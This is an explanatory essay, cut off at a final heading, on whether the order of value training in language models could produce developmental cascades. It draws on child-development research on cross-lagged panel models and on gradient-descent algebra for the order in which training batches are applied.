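# Does the Order of Value Training in AI Models Set Off Developmental Cascades?

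## What it would mean for value training to cascade

Language models acquire dispositions, such as honesty or a readiness to take correction, at different points in training. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, visible over many prompts, and a value is a disposition about what matters or what is right. Developmental psychologists have long argued that an early strength or problem in one part of a child's life changes how other parts develop. Whether something similar happens in models is an open question, and two copies of one model are enough to illustrate it.

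Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model to be honest and then to accept correction, which means stopping or changing its answer when the people responsible for it tell it to. A second copy gets the same examples with the two batches swapped. Do the copies end up behaving differently?

Value training would cascade if what a model learned from one batch of examples changed what it learned from the next. Suppose two copies of a model, only one of which already tends towards honesty, are trained on an example in which a user points out an error and the model concedes it. The honest copy might need only a small change to learn to concede when the user is right. For the other copy, the smallest change that fits the example might be to agree with anyone who objects, and later honesty training would then have to undo that habit. This example is hypothetical, and the opposite effect is about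 as plausible, since a model trained heavily on honesty first might stick to its answers and learn to accept correction more slowly.

Psychologists call such a process a developmental cascade. In *Developmental cascades*, Masten and Cicchetti (2010) use the term for the cumulative effects of many interactions in a developing system, which spread from one domain to another and have a lasting influence on the course of development. In one of their examples, a child's behaviour problems begin at home and then cause trouble with schoolwork and classmates, which contributes to depression. In a model, a cascade would be a lasting chain of effects in which an early change in one disposition alters the later development of another.

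### The stages of training, and where values come in

The Allen Institute for AI has documented the whole training process for one family of models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens that the team picked to improve code, mathematics and question answering. A shorter stage then gets the model used to long documents. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

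Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually through direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model then generates its own answers, and training makes those that score well more likely. GRPO, a common variant, compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. For the larger Olmo 3 model, training through the end of the long-context stage took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

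Pretraining text is already full of judgements about what is good, although values are usually said to arrive in those last days, roughly when developers start aiming at them. Olmo 3's midtraining data also deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning of the kind post-training uses. Models can also pick up values from data that nobody chose for that purpose. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two popular SFT datasets, one of real conversations with a chatbot and one of synthetic task instructions. Models trained on the conversations became more neutral on contested topics such as immigration, while those trained on the task instructions became more supportive. The datasets lean the same way, as 72.3% of the relevant examples in the first are neutral and 67% of those in the second are supportive. Further training on standard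 preference data changed the models' stances little, because the better and worse answers in those data differ more in style than in stance.

None of this would be visible in a finished model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that models are "snapshots of time-evolving processes" and that researchers should study the process. They can do so using checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Testing a series of checkpoints shows when a disposition appears. Researchers can also train copies of a single checkpoint separately, as in the example above, so that the copies differ only in their later training. Ettinger and colleagues released all their intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can do both.

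### Measuring a disposition

One answer says little about a model's disposition, because a model samples its words and may answer differently the next time. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. They drew 20 free-form answers per dilemma from each of 25 models, and a separate model classified each answer by the action it favored. In one dilemma, the user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and has checked neither their savings nor their work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, while all ten human annotators preferred to wait. The share of rash advice over hundreds of dilemmas is a usable score for impulsiveness, though a single rash answer doesn't show that a model is impulsive.

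Bhatia and colleagues do much the same for values. They ask a model 550 questions on 11 topics, collect five answers to each, and have GPT-4o classify the stance of every answer as support, neutral or oppose. The model's value on a topic is the average probability of each stance. They repeat this at successive checkpoints and plot the results as a curve. A model that has only been pretrained does not reliably answer questions, so they had to add the word "Response:" to the prompt. Part of any early jump in such a curve may therefore come from the model learning to answer.

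A model's answers about what it values are poor evidence of what it does, though asking would be easier. All 25 models in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The comparison used only dilemmas on which people disagree, so an obvious right answer cannot explain the mismatch.

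*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) suggests why this happens. Models were asked to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Their predictions correlated with measured behaviour at only 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but they did as well (0.28) when asked about capable AI agents in general. Models' self-descriptions seem to draw on a general and somewhat flattering picture of how AI assistants behave. Self-reports were a little more accurate for agents doing everyday tasks. In *AgentHabit* (2026), they matched a model's most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.

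Some dispositions may be exceptions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), stated attitudes to honesty did track honest behaviour within the same model, with regression coefficients between 0.30 and 0.47. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the link disappeared when the questionnaire and behavioural test were in separate sessions. So a questionnaire given at every checkpoint might measure honesty tolerably well but miss sycophancy, the disposition that honesty is supposed to influence. A study that relied on questionnaires could therefore report a cascade when only the model's self-descriptions had changed and its behaviour had not.

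### Five explanations for a difference

If the two copies behave differently after training on the same examples in opposite orders, a cascade is one of several possible explanations, and chance is the first to check. Every training run involves random choices, such as how the examples are shuffled, which are fixed by a number called the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a small Llama model that, after fine-tuning on the same data with the same settings, might score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed, though this was the most extreme case in the study. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance between identical recipes run with new seeds was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. Runs that start from scratch also differ in their initial weights, which affect when an ability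 appears, according to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). Branched runs share their starting weights, so they avoid that source of variation, but they can still differ because of shuffling. If chance is the whole explanation, repeating the honesty-first run with new seeds will produce results that differ from each other about as much as the two orders did.

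A recency effect would also separate the copies. Data that a model sees later in training have more influence on its behaviour, as Biderman and colleagues note, and overwrite part of what it learned earlier. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on value-laden reflections only in midtraining resisted jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) at least as well as models trained on them from the start, and they suspect recency is the reason. Under a recency effect, each copy would show most strongly whatever it learned last, and the gap between them would shrink once both went through the same further training.

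Carry-over is the reverse case, in which the first batch has an effect that the second fails to erase. That effect may extend beyond the disposition the developer was targeting, because training one disposition can immediately shift another. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports an example of this spillover. The study used GRPO to emphasise or suppress 20 randomly chosen values, then measured how often the model agreed with users when it should not have. Emphasising "self-expression" produced more of this sycophancy than suppressing it did, while emphasising "intellectual objectivity" produced less than suppressing it. The direction depended on whether the scoring guide for a value rewarded agreement. Honesty training could likewise shift a model's readiness to take correction before the model has seen any examples about correction. If carry-over accounts for the gap, that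 shift is already present when correction training begins, and correction training adds as much as it would have without the shift.

Honesty and acceptance of correction may also both reflect a shared latent trait, meaning a single unobserved property that affects several dispositions at once, such as a general tendency to act like a well-behaved assistant. Training on honesty examples would then strengthen the trait, and acceptance of correction would rise with it, without honesty itself having any influence. If so, dispositions that nobody trained should change too, and any other training that strengthens the trait equally should increase acceptance of correction as much as honesty examples do. The mixed signs in the sycophancy experiment are only weak evidence against such a trait, because a scoring guide that rewards agreement directly could easily mask its effect.

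The remaining explanation is gating, in which an earlier disposition changes how fast or how far a model learns a later one from the same data. A cascade requires gating. If gating occurs, identical correction examples will produce a larger or smaller gain in a copy of the model that has already had honesty training than in a copy that has not.

Research on topics other than values gives good reasons to take gating seriously. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to learn the features of animals and plants. Examples about dogs helped it learn about sparrows early on, when it was still separating animals from plants, but hindered it later, when it had to separate mammals from birds. The same data had opposite effects depending on what the network had already learned. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models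 that switched abruptly from one language to another, and concluded that early exposure can provide a basis for later learning even when it leaves no measurable skill in the first language. Gating could therefore occur even if a test for honesty just before the second batch found nothing.

Gating has an exact definition as a counterfactual. Call honesty A and acceptance of correction B, and let b( ) be a copy's score on B after the training named in the brackets. Then

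gating = [b(A, then B) − b(A)] − [b(neutral, then B) − b(neutral)]

The first bracket is the gain in B when a fixed course of B-training follows A-training. The second is the gain when the same course follows neutral training. There should be as much neutral training as A-training, because any additional training changes the weights.

In a made-up example scored out of 100, the neutral copy starts correction training at 40 and finishes at 60, while the honesty-trained copy starts at 50 because of spillover and finishes at 70. Both copies gain 20 points, so subtracting one gain from the other gives a gating effect of zero, and the honesty-trained copy's final 10-point lead is carry-over. Gating would be +10 if that copy had finished at 80 and −10 if it had finished at 60. Comparing only the final scores would give the wrong answer in all three cases, because the difference includes the 10-point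 head start.

Swapping the order, as in the opening example, does not quite give this number, because the correction-first copy shows what correction training achieves with no earlier training in honesty, not what it achieves after an equal amount of other training. Scores near the top of the scale can also distort the comparison. A copy that starts at 90 has little left to gain, so honesty training will seem to have held it back. A gating effect that disappears after a few thousand more training steps would not be a cascade in Masten and Cicchetti's sense.

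### The case for putting values first

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest statement of the view that order matters. It objects to the standard practice of building capabilities first and aligning values second, which it compares to putting lipstick on a pig, and proposes to "raise" a model with values from the first training token. Developers would rewrite the training corpus as the experience of a single first-person narrator who, for example, reads *Moby Dick* or learns about forestry from a kind grandfather. They would also order the material, starting with simple definitions of honesty, then moving to historical cases of corruption and its consequences, and leaving hard dilemmas from journalism, medicine and law until towards the end.

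The proposal combines two claims. The first, about carry-over, is that early values will be harder to remove because the model acquires its knowledge and skills along with them. The second, about gating, is that a model that learns the simple material first can build on it when it is later trained on the dilemmas. The first claim could be true of a model even if the second is not. The article, published by Aydin and colleagues in *Communications of the ACM* in January 2026, is an opinion piece without experiments. It relies on a comparison with raising a child, while warning against taking that comparison too far. Minder and colleagues have since trained models to test the part of the proposal about timing.

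In research on children, the standard statistical tool for inferring which of two variables influences the other is the cross-lagged panel model, which regresses each variable on the earlier values of both. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that fits one to measures of an AI model's values across its checkpoints. The nearest work has only half of this design. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) fits a cross-lagged model to repeated sessions between people and an AI, but it follows the course of the interaction, with no training between sessions. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) follows checkpoints from nine models in four families, but it tracks skills rather than values. It finds that skills emerge in a similar order in all nine models (the average rank correlation is 0.81). Most experiments on values instead test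 whether it helps to introduce a whole set of them earlier, or which post-training method should come first.

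## How cascades are tested in children, and how a shared trait can imitate one

Masten and Cicchetti describe several forms of cascade. An effect can run directly from one domain to another, as when aggression interferes with schoolwork. It can run in both directions, if doing badly at school also makes a child more aggressive. It can also be indirect. In one example from cognitive research, faster information processing improves children's working memory, and better working memory goes along with better reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

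Some cascades are good for the child. Developmental psychologists say that "competence begets competence," meaning that doing well at the tasks of one age helps a child with later ones. Getting on with classmates at eight, for example, may help with work and romantic relationships at twenty. In *One good thing leads to another*, Lewin-Bizan, Bowers and Lerner (2010) traced such a cascade in American adolescents, from parenting to self-regulation, then to a broad measure of healthy development, and then to the young people's contributions to their communities.

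The harmful cascade mentioned earlier is the "dual-failure" model of Gerald Patterson and colleagues at the Oregon Social Learning Center. In their model, inept parenting before a child starts school leads to behaviour problems at home. These lead to failure in lessons and with classmates, and then to depression. Children whose classmates reject them may also drift towards friends who encourage antisocial behaviour, which makes the behaviour problems worse.

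Several long studies have found parts of this chain. Obradović, Burt and Masten (2010), in *Testing a dual cascade model linking competence and symptoms over 20 years*, followed 205 people from childhood to adulthood. Conduct problems in childhood predicted lower school achievement in adolescence, which predicted weaker social competence in early adulthood, and that predicted anxiety and low mood. van Lier and Koot (2010) assessed 653 children every year from kindergarten to fourth grade and found that rejection and bullying by classmates linked early conduct problems to later low mood.

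Whether the chain is causal matters for treatment. If it is, a programme that reduces conduct problems at age five should also prevent some depression at fifteen. If conduct problems and depression merely share a cause, even a programme that eliminated the conduct problems might not prevent any depression.

### What a convincing test needs

Conduct problems and poor marks tend to go together from the start, so a child who has both at ten may already have had both at six. Masten and Cicchetti therefore want researchers to measure several domains repeatedly in the same children, and to control for each domain's stability over time and for the correlations between domains at each wave (one round of measurement). Without those controls, researchers can mistake a correlation that was already there for an effect of one domain on another.

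If waves of measurement are too close together, most of the influence appears as correlation within a wave, which doesn't show which trait influenced the other. A cascade may then become visible only when researchers leave a wave out. Some abilities also emerge too late to be measured from the start. Researchers can't measure success at work in a seven-year-old, so when success at school predicts it years later, the reason could be a cascade or a single broad competence that affects both.

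Researchers can also check whether some third variable, such as family income, explains the link. Even a study that does all of this can't establish cause. Masten and Cicchetti think the most convincing evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign children to a programme designed to set off a particular cascade.

The cross-lagged panel model turns the two statistical controls into an equation. With y for school performance and x for conduct problems, it is

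y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·x(t) + error

The coefficient a measures how stable school performance is. The cross-lagged coefficient, b, measures how much conduct problems add to the prediction of later school performance among children who started at the same level. A matching equation predicts later conduct problems, x(t+1), to test for influence in the other direction. The model lets the errors of the two equations correlate to account for links within a wave. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) cites a review of 270 articles in which more than 90% of the models for two-way influence were of this type.

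### Conduct, schoolwork and mood in 816 Dutch children

*The bidirectional pathways between internalizing and externalizing problems and academic performance* (van der Ende, Verhulst and Tiemeier, 2016) largely meets these conditions. It covers 816 children from the Dutch province of Zuid-Holland, who were six to ten years old at the first wave. Three more waves followed four, six and eight years later.

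At each wave, parents and teachers filled in closely matched questionnaires about the child's schoolwork, externalising problems (aggression and rule-breaking) and internalising problems (anxiety and depression). The analysis adjusted for the child's sex and the parents' occupations.

When the same person rates a child's behaviour and schoolwork, the ratings can show a link that isn't there. A mother who is worried about her son, for example, may judge both harshly. The researchers avoided this by fitting the model twice, once with parents rating behaviour and teachers rating schoolwork, and once with the roles swapped.

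When parents rated behaviour, the coefficient from externalising problems to later school performance was −0.22 over the four-year gap and −0.12 over each two-year gap. The researchers had put all scores on a common scale, so these numbers are in standard deviations. If two children start with the same school performance and internalising score, but one scores a standard deviation higher on externalising problems, the model predicts that this child will be 0.22 standard deviations behind the other at school four years later.

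School performance did not predict either kind of problem in this version. Internalising problems had one small effect on school performance, of +0.10 between the first two waves, which would mean that anxious or unhappy children did slightly better. Externalising problems were the most stable of the three measures, with coefficients of 0.67 to 0.70 from one wave to the next, compared with 0.31 to 0.40 for school performance. Part of that difference arises because mothers filled in most of the parents' questionnaires at every wave, while the teachers nearly always changed.

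When teachers rated behaviour and parents rated schoolwork, externalising problems again predicted worse school performance, but poor school performance now also predicted more problems of both kinds, with coefficients of −0.11 to −0.12. The coefficients did not differ reliably between boys and girls, or between children under and over twelve.

So the step from conduct problems to school failure appears whoever does the rating, while the step from school failure to low mood depends on who rates the mood. Van der Ende and colleagues recommend treating externalising problems to protect children's schooling, which assumes that b measures an influence.

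### How a fixed trait produces a false cascade

Suppose that neither x nor y ever affects the other. Each child has a fixed trait T, which might be a general capacity for self-control, and every score is that trait plus noise:

x(t) = T + noise

y(t) = T + noise

Each score has its own independent noise, and T and every noise term have variance 1. Each score therefore has variance 2, and any two scores have covariance 1 because they share only T.

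A researcher who doesn't know this regresses y at the second wave on y and x at the first. The coefficients have to reproduce the covariance of the second-wave y with each of the two first-wave scores, which gives two equations:

2a + b = 1

a + 2b = 1

The solution is a = b = 1/3, so x appears to have a substantial effect on later y after controlling for earlier y, even though it has none.

This happens because y at the first wave is only a noisy measure of T. Controlling for it does not fully control for T, and x contains further information about the same trait. The best estimate of a child's T gives the two scores and the population average of zero a weight of one third each. In this example, x predicts y just as a second thermometer helps to predict tomorrow's reading on the first.

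A bigger sample would make the false effect look more certain. With 816 children, as in the Dutch study, the standard error of b would be about 0.03, a tenth of the false effect. The equation for x also gives 1/3, so the researcher would report a two-way cascade.

Unequal noise can make the influence look stronger in one direction. If the noise in y has a variance of 3 instead of 1, the standardised coefficient is 0.30 from x to y and 0.20 from y to x. Conduct problems would seem to affect school performance more than the reverse, only because the conduct questionnaire was more accurate.

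*Inconclusive prospective associations between maternal emotional expressiveness and children's callous-unemotional traits* (2026) reanalyses a study of 561 mothers and children that had reported a two-way influence between how openly mothers express emotion and how callous their children are. The mothers had rated both. According to the reanalysis, a common cause alone could produce a cross-lagged effect of 0.33.

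As a check, it also predicts the change in y from the first-wave x in three ways: holding the first y constant, holding the second y constant, and holding neither constant. For the fixed trait above, the three coefficients are +1/3, −1/3 and 0. There is little reason to believe that x raises y when the sign of the effect depends on which score, if any, the researcher holds constant.

### Separating a child's usual level from changes

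Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed with algebra and simulations that the standard model can give spurious results when people differ in stable, trait-like ways. Their alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, first splits each score into three parts:

score = average of all children at that wave + the child's own stable level + deviation

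It then applies the cross-lagged equations to the deviations alone. The coefficient b now measures whether a child who is above their usual level of conduct problems later falls below their usual level at school. Correlation between the stable levels of x and y, however strong, does not affect b. In the fixed-trait example, T is part of the stable levels and the deviations are pure noise, so b is correctly zero.

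The model needs at least three waves. Two waves of x and y give ten variances and covariances, and the older model already has ten unknowns. The stable levels of x and y add three more unknowns, their two variances and their covariance. Three waves give 21 variances and covariances, just enough to estimate the model's 20 unknowns.

With only two waves of data, researchers cannot tell whether each score depends only on the one before or whether a fixed trait shapes them all. In the first case, correlations shrink as the gap between waves gets longer. If each wave correlates with the next at 0.5, the first and third should correlate at 0.25. A fixed trait produces correlations that stay the same however long the gap.

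The simple correlations that van der Ende and colleagues publish allow a rough check of this kind. Parent-rated externalising problems at the first wave had a correlation of −0.22 with school performance four years later, −0.13 after six years and −0.08 after eight. A fixed shared trait would not produce that decline by itself.

When teachers rated behaviour, the correlations were −0.27, −0.22 and −0.26. School performance at the first wave likewise correlated with later internalising problems at −0.10, −0.20 and −0.14, with no sign of fading. The step from school failure to low mood is the less secure of the two steps because it appeared only in the analysis using teacher ratings, which is also the one that looks most like the effect of a shared trait.

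Usami notes that in practice the two models often give different results for an effect's direction, size and even sign. The difference matters for the dual-failure model. *Mediating Factors in Within-Person Developmental Cascades of Externalising, Internalising and ADHD Symptoms* tested whether parental involvement, harsh parenting, peer problems or poor school achievement carried the effect of earlier externalising and ADHD symptoms on later problems. None of the four did once the analysis had separated changes within a child from differences between children.

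Few cascades of any kind remained, and those that did depended on who rated the children. Parents' reports suggested that ADHD symptoms at seven led to externalising problems, which led to more ADHD symptoms at eleven, but teachers' reports did not. *Dynamic interplay of developing internalising and externalising mental health from early childhood* (2024) reviews studies of whether internalising and externalising problems affect each other. Some found no effects, some found effects in one direction and others found small effects in both, and the paper calls the results inconclusive.

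### What the random intercept cannot remove

A random intercept removes only what stays constant. Suppose the shared trait T changes, so that a child keeps half of it from one wave to the next and new influences make up the rest. If the variances are the same as before and x and y still don't influence each other, the older model gives a false effect of 0.17. The random-intercept model fitted to three waves reduces this only to 0.125, because it treats part of the changing trait as a fixed level and leaves the rest in the deviations.

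A trait that grows causes a similar problem. If self-control develops faster in some children than in others, the gap between them widens at every wave. A constant cannot capture that widening, so some of it ends up in the deviations of both x and y, where it can be mistaken for influence between them. Usami points out the related assumption that a child's stable level is unrelated to the deviations around it.

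Events during the study can also imitate a cascade. If a divorce makes a child aggressive at once and harms schoolwork a year later, aggression will predict the drop in marks, although the divorce caused both and the child's stable level played no part. *Unmasking artifactual links* points out more generally that random-intercept models are still regressions, so they assume that researchers have included every confounder and measured it without error.

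The interval between waves also remains a problem. A bad spring at home might affect a child's marks that summer but have no visible effect when the researchers return two years later. If they return after a month, they can miss effects that take a year to appear.

These limits help to explain why the older model still has defenders. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, describes their main argument, which is that many psychological theories are about lasting differences between people, and the random-intercept model sets those differences aside. Lucas (2023) argues against the defenders in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*.

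The dual-failure model is arguably such a theory. A boy might be aggressive from the age of five to fifteen and fall further behind at school because of it. Since his aggression is part of his stable level, an analysis based only on the years when he is more aggressive than usual could miss most of the damage, especially if it began before the first wave.

The random-intercept model can miss a real cascade, as defenders of the older model say, but the older model doesn't measure the missing part either. In the fixed-trait example, the differences between children are permanent, and the older model still gives an estimated influence of 1/3 when the true influence is zero. Choosing the older model because a theory concerns lasting differences does not remove the confounding between those differences.

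### How mutual help can produce a general factor

The stable differences could themselves result from cascades. Psychologists have known for a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the usual explanation is a single underlying factor of general intelligence, or g. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) showed that the same correlations can arise without g.

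They compare the mind to a lake. A survey of many lakes might find that those with cleaner water also have more fish and more kinds of plants, so a factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality. Biologists would not need to look for a hidden cause, because the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. In the same way, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and these strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory.

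In their mutualism model, each ability xᵢ grows according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ·xᵢ·(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ·Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ·xⱼ·xᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over all other abilities j

The first term is ordinary growth, which is fast at first and levels off at a limit Kᵢ, with aᵢ setting the speed. The second term is the help from other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j contributes to the growth of ability i. Children differ in their limits K, but the model has no common cause, and a child's limit for one ability is independent of their limit for another.

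Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, and this happens when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ·xⱼ. For two abilities that help each other equally, with strength c, the final levels are

x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂

x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁

If the two limits vary equally and independently, the final levels correlate at 2c/(1 + c²). When c = 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, so fairly modest help between two abilities makes them clearly related even though their limits are unrelated.

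Testing people once can't always distinguish a cascade from a fixed trait. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) notes that a mutualism model in which all abilities help each other equally implies exactly the same covariances as a single factor that affects all of them equally. A web of cascades can therefore look like a fixed trait, just as a fixed trait can look like a cascade in the 1/3 example. The same ambiguity applies to general factors in the behaviour of AI models.

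Following people over time can help, because mutualism predicts that a high level of one ability speeds up growth in the other. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) tested this in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took part in both waves, about a year and a half apart on average. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. The mutualism model explained the changes better than a general factor did.

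Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight, this time with three waves of testing. Their simulations showed that if a rival model had been correct, data of this kind would have favoured it almost every time. That rules out the rivals they tested. Neither study taught children vocabulary to see whether their reasoning improved, so an unmeasured factor could still be influencing growth in both abilities.

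Gilles Gignac objects to the mutualism model because the general factor seems to be stable from the age of three, whereas correlations that arise through mutual help should start low and rise during childhood. Van der Maas and a colleague dispute the premise in a published reply. The 2017 article concedes that the model is very simple. For example, it gives every child the same pattern of help between abilities, which is unlikely to be true. The article also says that mutual help, shared processes and central abilities might all contribute to the correlations.

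### Predictions compared with experiments

Random assignment helps separate the effect of an early skill from that of a shared trait, because it changes the skill without selecting children who were already different. If early skill drives later skill, children whose skills a programme has raised should stay ahead by about as much as the correlations predict. Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for mathematics in *Risky Business*. Some of them had earlier published correlational studies of the kind they were testing.

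Bailey and colleagues used data from TRIAD, a trial in Massachusetts and New York that randomly assigned 42 schools to either a new preschool mathematics curriculum or their usual teaching. They estimated how well mathematics scores at the end of preschool predicted later scores in the control schools, adjusting for earlier achievement and family background. A child one standard deviation ahead at the end of preschool was still more than 0.40 standard deviations ahead in fifth grade, about six years later.

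Pupils taught the new curriculum were 0.63 standard deviations ahead at the end of preschool. Bailey and colleagues rescaled this initial advantage to 1.0 to compare the two sets of figures. On that scale, the advantage fell to 0.46 within a year. It was 0.08 and −0.02 on two tests in fourth grade, and 0.14 in fifth grade, which they could not distinguish statistically from zero. The correlational prediction was close to the measured advantage after one year but far too high after that.

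Researchers call this pattern fade-out, and it is common. Bailey and colleagues cite a review of 67 good studies of early education, which found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations at the end of a programme and about 0.10 over the following year.

Bailey and colleagues think the children who were ahead in the control schools had lasting advantages, such as general cognitive ability or a supportive home, that kept them ahead year after year and that the curriculum did not supply. They consider this a better explanation than the curriculum teaching too narrow a skill, since the curriculum had improved counting, pattern recognition, geometry and measurement.

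A second test, which needs no experiment, is whether early mathematics predicts later mathematics much better than it predicts later reading. It should if early mathematics helps later mathematics because addition builds on counting and multiplication builds on addition. In a national sample of American children, early mathematics predicted the two almost equally well after first grade. Some overlap is plausible, since both subjects depend on understanding language, but Bailey and colleagues doubt that learning to count helps reading as much as it helps arithmetic.

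They then tried a state-trait model, which is similar to the random-intercept model. In it, a child's mathematics score depends on the previous year's score and on an unmeasured factor that influences the child throughout development. Both models need at least three waves of data.

Across three observational datasets, the state-trait model estimated that about a third of an advantage carries over from one year to the next (0.29 to 0.35, depending on how the datasets were weighted). The experiments implied 0.39 to 0.44. The state-trait model's predictions fell within the margin of error for all five effects measured in TRIAD, while the ordinary regression's predictions did so for only one.

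This is good evidence that leaving out stable differences exaggerates how long an early advantage lasts. It does not show what those differences are, and the comparison assumes that the curriculum did not change them. A separate analysis of the TRIAD data supports that assumption. It found that the curriculum had no effect on the persistent factor, although Bailey and colleagues want to see this finding replicated. Fade-out also does not show that early skills have no effect on later learning, because part of the advantage survived the first year.

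TRIAD followed one subject, whereas a cascade crosses from one domain to another. In *Using experimental variation to examine the (co-)development of cognitive and social-emotional skills*, Hart, Botvin and colleagues (2026) looked for effects across domains in a trial of Head Start, the American preschool programme for children from poor families. The trial had randomly offered or refused places to 4,667 children through 84 local agencies. Hart and colleagues treated each agency as a separate small experiment. If skills cascade, the agencies that raised cognitive skills most by the end of the programme should later show larger gains in social and emotional skills, even after allowing for each agency's initial effect on those skills.

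About 38% of a program's effect on cognitive skills remained after one year, and 27% remained after two. Hart and colleagues also estimated this persistence from ordinary correlations among children in the control group. Those estimates were on average 67% too high for cognitive and social-emotional skills together, which agrees with Bailey and colleagues' finding.

The correlational estimates did not exaggerate the links between domains as consistently. In the experimental estimates, a gain of one standard deviation in cognitive skills predicted a later gain of about 0.2 in social and emotional skills, while the correlational estimates were smaller, at 0.08 to 0.15. From social and emotional skills to later cognitive skills, the experimental estimates were 0.01, 0.04 and 0.24, and the correlational estimates were 0.05 to 0.07.

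This evidence is too weak to conclude that cross-lagged estimates are reliable. Only one of the six experimental estimates for links between domains was statistically significant. Head Start had almost no average effect on social and emotional skills, so there was little effect to trace over time. An agency that taught vocabulary well may also have done other things well. On average, each agency contributed fewer than 50 children with usable data, so even a large bias in the correlational estimates could have gone unnoticed.

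## Why the order of training can change what a model learns

Training changes a model's weights by a known rule, so we can calculate how much the order of two batches should matter, at least when each batch moves the weights only a little.

Each batch has a loss, which measures how badly the model does on it. The gradient, g, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. At each step, gradient descent, the basic training method, multiplies the gradient by a small step size, η, and subtracts the result from the weights. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change.

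Start with weights θ and take one step on batch A, which moves the weights to θ − η g_A. The next step, on batch B, uses B's gradient at this new position, which is about g_B − η H_B g_A. The copy that learns A first therefore ends at

θ_AB = θ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A

and the copy that learns B first ends at

θ_BA = θ − η g_B − η g_A + η² H_A g_B

The first-order steps are the same in both and cancel, which leaves

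θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

All gradients and Hessians here are evaluated at the starting weights. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that for smooth losses the error in this formula shrinks with the cube of the step size. Halving the step size halves what the model learns from each batch but cuts the order effect to a quarter.

The term H_B g_A measures how much learning A changes the effect of batch B, and H_A g_B measures the reverse. If the two terms are equal, the copies finish in nearly the same place even though each batch changed the effect of the other. So finding no difference after swapping two batches does not rule out gating.

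### A model with two weights

Gating is easiest to see in a model with only two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The losses are

loss A = ½(a − 1)²

loss B = ½(ab − 1)²

Batch A teaches the model to set a to 1, and batch B teaches it to make the product ab equal to 1. The gradient of A is (a − 1, 0), and the gradient of B is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). The step size is 1.

If A comes first, its gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, 0), so the weights move to (1, 0). The gradient of B is now (0, −1), and the second step takes the weights to (1, 1), where both losses are zero. If B comes first, its gradient is (0, 0), because changing either weight alone leaves the product at 0. The first step leaves the weights at (0, 0), the step on A moves them to (1, 0), and the model has not learned B at all.

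The difference between the two endpoints is (0, 1), and the formula gives the same result. At the start, g_A = (−1, 0) and g_B = (0, 0). H_B has 0 on its diagonal and −1 in the other two places, so H_B g_A = (0, 1), while H_A g_B = (0, 0). The formula has no error here, even with such a large step, because B's gradient changes in proportion to a while b is 0.

The step on A leaves the loss on B at ½, so a test of B just before B-training would show no spillover. But it determines whether B-training removes all of that loss or none of it.

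The effect needn't last, though. One more step on B takes the second copy to (1, 1) as well, and the difference is gone.

A small change to the example makes the effect of early training permanent. Suppose one copy's early training sets a to −1 instead of 1. A step on B then lowers b to −1, since (−1) × (−1) is also 1, whereas the same batch raised b in the original A-first copy. Both copies now fit B perfectly, so further training on B will not bring them together. In this example, early training has a lasting effect because the later data allow more than one solution and the early training determines which one the model reaches.

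### How well the formula predicts real models

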